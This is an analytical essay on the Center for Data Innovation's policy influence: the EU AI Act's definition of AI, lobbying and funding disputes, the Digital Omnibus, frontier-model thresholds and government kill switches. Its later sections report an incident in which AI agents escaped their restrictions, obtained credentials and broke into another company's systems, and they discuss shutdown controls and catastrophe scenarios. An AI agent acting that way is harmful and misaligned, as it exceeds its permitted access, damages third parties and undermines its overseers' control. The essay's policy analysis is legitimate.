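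That example is good because the purpose is on the Act's high-risk list and the technology is trivial. Others are less convincing. Barczentewicz and Mueller also counted a bank's tool for finding customers' case files as high-risk because it "relates to access to financial services", but the Act lists credit scoring, which is much narrower. CEPS had found the same confusion between a sector and a use in the €31 billion estimate.

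They offered legislators two ways to fix the definition. The first was to cover only "black-box" machine learning, whose outputs people cannot understand or trace. They admitted that this would penalise accurate systems merely for being hard to explain. The second was to define AI by what it can do, as they said the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had done.

The Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, agreed its position in December 2022. It removed statistical methods from the definition but kept logic-based ones, and it did not limit machine learning to black boxes. The Council thus made only one of the three changes in the Center's first option. The final Act has no black-box test either. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, whether or not anyone can explain them. But its recitals exclude software that only follows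 rules written entirely by people, such as the school's macro. The Act therefore went further in addressing the Center's practical complaint than in adopting its proposed wording.

In February 2023 the Center tried again with a report by Grady. His proposed definition, published by ITIF, covered only machine learning systems whose parameters are "unknown to the provider or user". It came two months after the Council had settled its position, so it cannot have influenced that position. Grady had evidently narrowed the Council's wording, since his text and the Council's definition both include the words "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives using machine learning".

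The earlier report could still have played a part, but so could lobbying by the US government and large technology companies. Schyns (2023) examined the negotiations in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. She found that the US government had sent the Council's Czech presidency a paper in September 2022 calling the definition "over-inclusive". She also cited Joanna Bryson's view that Google had long wanted a narrow definition. Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) attributed the change to a "lobby blitz" by large technology companies. That is plausible, but Schyns acknowledged that the Council's secrecy made it hard to determine how the lobbying had worked.

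Parliament also moved towards a narrower definition, which Schyns traced to NIST. The Center had pointed to NIST in 2021, but the NIST definition it quoted referred to functions "normally associated with human intelligence", and the final Act does not include that criterion.

### Meetings with members of Parliament

Schyns also counted 1,012 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had recorded with 551 lobbyists by mid-January 2023. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. The last four organisations in the top ten had nine each. The Center is not in the top ten, so it had at most eight recorded meetings. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 percent of all meetings, and universities, think tanks and research institutes for about 13 percent.

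These numbers probably leave out many meetings. Only the MEPs leading work on the law had to report their meetings, and some of them did so only after Schyns contacted them. Parliamentary assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not have to report any. The count also leaves out the Council, which was the first to narrow the definition and whose diplomats do not have to declare meetings with lobbyists. By this count, the Center was not among the most visible lobbyists in Parliament, but it could have had useful contacts that nobody recorded.

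Even frequent access did not guarantee results. Google, Microsoft and the US government all argued against heavy duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Microsoft also saw no need for a separate section on these models, but the final Act has a chapter on them.

### The Apply AI filing and the Digital Omnibus

In June 2025 the Center responded to a Commission consultation on how to increase the use of AI in Europe. Its *Written Evidence Submission on the European Union's Apply AI Strategy* (2025) proposed a fund to help public bodies adopt AI, more help for turning research into products, and priority for sectors that already share data. The Center also asked the Commission to simplify AI regulation for companies of every size. It argued that small firms depend on platforms that large firms build, so rules that delay a large firm's product also hold back its smaller customers. Its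 examples of delayed or withheld products came from Google and Meta, whose parent companies are ITIF donors.

The Commission was already planning to simplify its rules, and the filing praised it for recognising the need. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data and AI. Parliament approved the part on the AI Act in June 2026, and the Council gave final approval by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

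The table compares the Center's requests on AI regulation with the amended Act. The dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, which its research service updated in October 2026. The description of the simplified duties comes from *EU AI Act implementation*, a summary by the research project ALFIE.

| The Center's position in June 2025 | The AI Act after the Omnibus |
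|---|---|
| Simpler rules for companies of every size, including developers of the largest models | Simpler duties for smaller organisations |
| Clear guidance on how to comply | One technical standard for high-risk systems published by October 2026, with the rest still in development |
| Broad access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision | Each country has until August 2027 to open one, a year later than the original deadline |
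| No request for a delay | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The Center's filing did not request the Omnibus's largest concession to companies, the delay to the high-risk rules. The delay also has an obvious explanation, which is that the technical standards detailing how companies can meet those rules were late. Europe's standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August.

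The Omnibus also added restrictions, banning AI tools for making nonconsensual intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, the day the Center called for a pause on new AI regulation. The European Parliament (2026) stressed in its announcement that the amended Act keeps its main provisions and its risk-based approach.

Critics disagree about how much the technology industry gained. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reviewed the Commission's proposals article by article and attributed many of the changes to lobbying by large technology companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the adopted AI changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. The two campaign groups covered the whole package, including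 changes to data protection law, before legislators had amended it. For the AI Act, Raposo's reading fits the outcome better, because companies got more time but most of the high-risk duties the Center wanted to lighten are still in the law.

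## How critics have judged the Center, and the replies

Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl had been criticising the Center for more than five years by the time they reviewed the Omnibus. Their first complaint was about its funding.

### The Transparency Register complaints

In 2020 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared entries in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of organisations that lobby its institutions. Their *Big Tech Lobbying* reports that Google's entry listed a membership of the Center, but the Center's entry named no members or funders. The Center's position paper on the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that the Commission was then preparing, also mentioned no ties to technology companies. The groups called this a clear violation of the register's code of conduct, which requires lobbyists to declare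 the interests they promote and, where applicable, the clients or members they represent. Corporate Europe Observatory filed complaints against the Center and ITIF.

Two months later, ALTER-EU, a coalition that included both groups, described the rules differently. In *Privileged and unbalanced access by Big Tech lobby* (2020), a letter to the EU commissioner Thierry Breton, the coalition accused the Center of refusing to say which companies funded it. But it acknowledged that EU rules did not require think tanks to disclose their funding sources, and asked the Commission to close the loophole.

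The case against the Center therefore depends on whether Google was a member or only a donor. Google's entry used the word "membership", which supports the complaint. However, the two groups had themselves suggested that Microsoft might be using its list of memberships to disclose financial support for another think tank, and Google could have done the same. The Center may or may not have broken a rule, but an official who read its paper in 2020 could not have learned from it that the Center was supported by Google, which the new law would regulate.

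It is unclear whether, or how, the register's secretariat ruled on the complaints. In *The Lobby Network*, a later report for the same two groups, Bank, Duffy and colleagues (2021) credit public pressure with getting the Center to list its funders, which they say it did only after the groups had publicly questioned its ties to technology companies. Even then, the Center did not name them on its own website or in the papers it sent to policymakers. A ruling might not have settled the matter. In February 2024 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the secretariat had handled two unrelated complaints.

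ALTER-EU also objected that Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, planned to attend the Center's AI conference on 1 December 2020. It asked commissioners to avoid events held by groups that did not disclose their ties to large technology companies. The Center for Data Innovation's *European AI Policy Conference* lists no speech by Vestager in the programme, but she may have had reasons unrelated to the objection for not speaking.

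### The board, the donors and ITIF's reply

In July 2021, The Next Web named eight ITIF board members, seven of whom worked for technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip companies TSMC and Qualcomm. The eighth, Vonya McCann, had headed government affairs at the telephone company Sprint until 2020. A board seat is a closer tie than a donation, because boards usually appoint a think tank's president and approve its budget. But The Next Web called the eight "just a few" of the members and gave no total, so readers could not tell whether technology companies held a majority. It also gave no example of a board member changing the Center's work.

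*Innovation or irrelevance*, a 2026 paper by the Dutch research group SOMO, calls the Center "a Big Tech-funded think-tank" and counts the €31 billion figure as part of a campaign of "economic scaremongering" against the AI Act. SOMO argues more broadly that large technology companies fund many separate organisations, whose agreement then looks like broad independent support. Its best evidence that the companies do this deliberately is a leaked Google memo that proposed mobilising academics and think tanks against new EU rules, though the memo was about the EU's platform laws rather than the AI Act.

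SOMO invited the organisations it criticised to respond. Silva and Norigami (2026), in *SOMO alleges that Big Tech is distorting democracy and dismantling safeguards*, report that none of the large technology companies did, but ITIF was among the groups that replied. ITIF called the link between its funding and its conclusions "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and accused SOMO of making an ad hominem attack to avoid the substance of ITIF's analysis. It said it would have reached the same conclusions without technology companies' money, and that it had criticised those companies and supported reforms they disliked. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, describes ITIF's code of ethics as grounded partly in "independence from external direction or bias".

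ITIF is right that a list of donors cannot refute an estimate. CEPS found an error in the €31 billion figure, and that error would be just as serious whoever funded ITIF. SOMO quotes the figure without explaining the error, so its main objection is to ITIF's funding.

But ITIF was mostly answering a charge that SOMO had not made. SOMO accepts that each organisation may believe its own analysis, but argues that companies choose whom to fund. If a dozen economists hold honest but different views of a law, and companies fund only the three who oppose it, those three can hire staff, publish every week and hold conferences. Policymakers then hear more opposition than there is among economists as a whole, even though nobody has changed their mind. ITIF could contribute to this imbalance even if it were completely independent.

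The critics' evidence also shows that funding does not reliably predict a think tank's positions. Bank and colleagues linked CERRE, a Brussels research centre, to eight of the ten digital companies that spent most on EU lobbying, yet they considered its study of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, "rather balanced". Bruegel, another think tank with technology funding, had asked for stricter merger controls. Bank and colleagues discuss the Center among the think tanks that seem to represent the companies' interests outright, but their evidence on the Center concerns its disclosure, and they do not test its arguments.

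A better test of ITIF's independence is whether it takes positions that would cost its donors money. In June 2026 it took a position that would save them money, opposing a bill to restrict how the largest digital platforms design and manage their products. ACT's *Coalition Urges Congress to Reject AICOA* (2026) announced a letter against the bill from more than 30 organisations and individuals, led by ITIF and ACT. SOMO says that ACT, a trade association, is mainly funded by Apple, though ACT denies that its sponsors have any say over its positions. Several of the companies with the most to lose from such a bill are ITIF donors. But ITIF has long believed that large companies should compete under few restrictions, so the letter fits its principles as well as its donors' interests.

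Castro's disagreement with Anthropic's chief executive is only weak evidence of independence, because he was defending companies' freedom to continue what they were doing, which harms none of them. ITIF could answer its critics better by naming the reforms it has supported against its donors' wishes and the donors who stood to lose from them.

### Targeted advertising and civil rights

The Center's critics on privacy have a stronger argument than the one about its funding. While the EU was negotiating the Digital Services Act, civil society groups and some MEPs wanted to ban surveillance advertising, in which companies track what people do online to decide which advertisements to show them. They preferred contextual advertising, which matches an advertisement to the page it appears on, for example by showing running shoes beside an article about marathons. Before Parliament voted, the Center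 said that "data-driven advertising has been unfairly accused of undermining privacy" and that it helped small businesses and start-ups reach new customers.

SOMO objects that the large technology companies take the same position, which is true but has no bearing on whether small businesses benefit. Supporters of the ban answered more directly that tracking was intrusive, made it easier to manipulate consumers, and trapped small businesses and media companies into buying advertising from the large platforms. The disagreement is partly over how well contextual advertisements find customers. If they work almost as well as advertisements based on tracking, small businesses would lose little from a ban. If they work much worse, the Center is right that a ban would hurt small businesses, although legislators might still think privacy is worth it.

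Copenhagen Economics, a consultancy, estimated that the law's limits on personalised advertising could reduce EU output by €76 billion to €106 billion a year. These are the best-known figures, but Google commissioned the research, so they do not settle the dispute. The critics also had support from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog. Bank and colleagues report that it recommended phasing out targeted advertising based on pervasive tracking and eventually prohibiting it. Legislators dropped the full ban. SOMO attributes this to the lobbying campaign as a whole rather than to the Center.

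Facial recognition raises a similar dispute over whether to ban a technology or regulate its uses. At the Center's 2020 conference, Sepp Hochreiter, a machine learning professor in Linz, pointed out that facial recognition relies on technology similar to that used to detect tumours, so legislators needed to distinguish carefully between applications. This is a good argument against banning the underlying technology, but not against banning one application, such as police scanning crowds, because hospitals could still use the technology to detect tumours.

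Rights campaigners and the Center object to how the AI Act works, but for opposite reasons. SOMO says 37 of the 56 members of the expert group that advised the Commission on AI represented the technology industry. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation with a seat on the group, complained that industry dominated it. SOMO argues that the Commission then treated AI as a product-safety matter and left private standards bodies to interpret duties that concern fundamental rights. The Center objects that the Act imposes those duties on too many products.

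In the United States, the Center's own staff do not entirely agree about civil rights. Maldonado wrote in August 2026 that rules on discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data form a separate but important layer of AI law, citing state measures in Colorado, Illinois and California. Nine months earlier, Castro had argued that federal preemption should remove state protections that apply only when AI is involved. Colorado's statute specifically concerns automated decision-making, so it seems unlikely to survive Castro's proposal.

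### Support from officials and allies

Some officials have agreed with the Center in public, at least at its own events. At the 2020 conference, Dita Charanzová, a vice-president of the European Parliament, said that conformity assessments for AI would cause delays and costs and should be the exception. She also opposed banning technologies such as biometrics. Michel van Leeuwen, who directed AI policy at the Dutch justice ministry, argued that existing laws already dealt with some concerns about AI, and gave the example of labour law and recruitment tools. Mueller later made much the same case against the AI Act.

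Charanzová and van Leeuwen spoke before the Commission had proposed the Act and more than seven months before Mueller published his estimate, so the estimate cannot have persuaded them. Their speeches show that the Center had sympathetic listeners in Brussels and The Hague, but they are weaker evidence of official opinion generally, because the Center chose the speakers and wrote the summary of their remarks. Phillip Malloch, a policy director at Facebook, was on the same panel as van Leeuwen.

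In Washington, Michael Kratsios, then the US Chief Technology Officer, spoke at a Center for Data Innovation forum on AI in September 2019. His speech is evidence that the Center had access to senior officials, but it does not show that he endorsed the Center's research.

Eline Chivot, who had represented the Center in Brussels, became senior adviser on digital policy to the European People's Party, whose members form the leading group in the European Parliament. Her appointment may be the clearest vote of confidence in the Center. Bank and colleagues called it a problematic case of the revolving door, because a German member of the same group, Andreas Schwab, was leading Parliament's work on the Digital Markets Act. They also noted that while still at the Center, Chivot had spoken about that law at a Google-sponsored debate held by the party's think tank. The party evidently valued her knowledge,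 and the Center gained a former colleague close to the negotiations. Bank and colleagues do not identify any resulting change to the law.

The Next Web attacked the Center's motives but wrote in the same article that the Center "does a great job of explaining" how the AI Act works.

### Frontier models and kill switches

The Center's recent work conflicts with the views of people who worry less about technology companies' power than about AI systems becoming uncontrollable. The two sides disagree least about which models the law should treat as frontier models. California, New York, Illinois and the draft Great American AI Act define them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10²⁶. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that amount, but lets the developer show that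 the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

Maldonado argues in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that fixed thresholds for training compute will include too many models and still miss dangerous ones. No model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ operations when the Biden administration introduced that threshold in 2023. The research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models to have crossed it by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Developers are also learning to train equally capable models with less compute. They can use distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs and reproduces much of its behaviour. Newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a training threshold does not count.

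Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with industry, and update it regularly. She praises the AI Act for already allowing something similar. Such praise is unusual in the Center for Data Innovation's writing on Europe.

Her point about missed models should appeal to safety advocates. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them, which her argument suggests was a mistake. Her warning about a "compliance tax" on harmless models is weaker. As she notes, California reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so 200 frontier models would not necessarily mean 200 heavily regulated companies. Compute also has a practical advantage over capability, because a developer can estimate it before training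 starts. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then some of the risks that safety rules address may already be present.

The two sides disagree more sharply about kill switches. In the Center's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem*, Kertai opposes laws that would make developers maintain a way for the government to shut down their AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced such a bill in July 2026. A similar bill from Senator John Kennedy failed on the Senate floor in September. That same month, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered his administration to develop safety recommendations that include a kill switch.

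Kertai makes several objections:

- Hackers would want to seize the mechanism, or could send forged shutdown orders.
- Companies can already shut down their own services, and a narrower step, such as cancelling an agent's passwords, may work better.
- Developers of open-weight models may have no way to switch off other people's copies.
- Foreign customers may stop trusting American AI if Washington can turn it off.

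He accepts that an emergency shutdown could be useful when officials have identified a dangerous system and stopping it would end the threat. But he argues that dangerous systems are hard to identify and that shutdown is only part of the response. He cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions, obtained credentials and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not publicly connect the activity to its agents until four days later. It then had to cancel credentials and rebuild compromised infrastructure, which no kill switch would have done.

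The open-weight objection is strong, since no order to a developer can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Two of the other objections conflict. If companies can already shut down their services, hackers already have a mechanism to attack, and the only new risk comes from the channel that carries the government's orders. Kertai's evidence on foreign trust has a similar problem. He cites the Commerce Department forcing Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, but that happened without a kill switch law. A statute specifying when officials could order a shutdown might reassure customers more than the present uncertainty does. His argument also leaves open what should happen if a company can stop a dangerous system but decides not to.

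### Whether to slow down

In his Center for Data Innovation essay replying to Coxon and Hubinger, Castro also compares fears about AI with earlier fears that came to nothing. Engineers once imagined self-replicating nanomachines consuming the world, and physicists suggested that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that would swallow the planet.

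These comparisons are weaker than they look. Any list of past predictions of human extinction will contain only false alarms, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. The collider is also a poor match for AI. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, but safety researchers have no such natural experiment for AI systems more capable than people.

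Castro also argues that more capable systems are not necessarily more dangerous, because they may be better at recognising harmful actions and following constraints. That is possible, but recognising harm and avoiding it are different skills, and developers have to teach both successfully. He adds that self-driving cars and household robots are still limited. Hubinger could accept this without changing his estimate. According to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, *AISN #81*, he considers current models low-risk, so his warning is about systems that companies may build in the next decade.

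The Center's own articles disagree somewhat about how much has already happened. Castro wrote on 16 September that researchers had demonstrated parts of the path to catastrophe in controlled settings. Two days later, Kertai described the Hugging Face incident, in which agents got past their containment and accessed another company's real systems. OpenAI then contained them, and nothing in Kertai's account suggests they had a goal of their own that conflicted with people's interests. But the incident is evidence that some of the steps Castro lists can occur outside a laboratory.

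Castro argues that better models would help safety researchers. Supporters of a slowdown can also reply that the same models may create new dangers faster than researchers can study them. His case depends on safety research keeping up with capability, and he gives reasons why it could but no evidence that it will.
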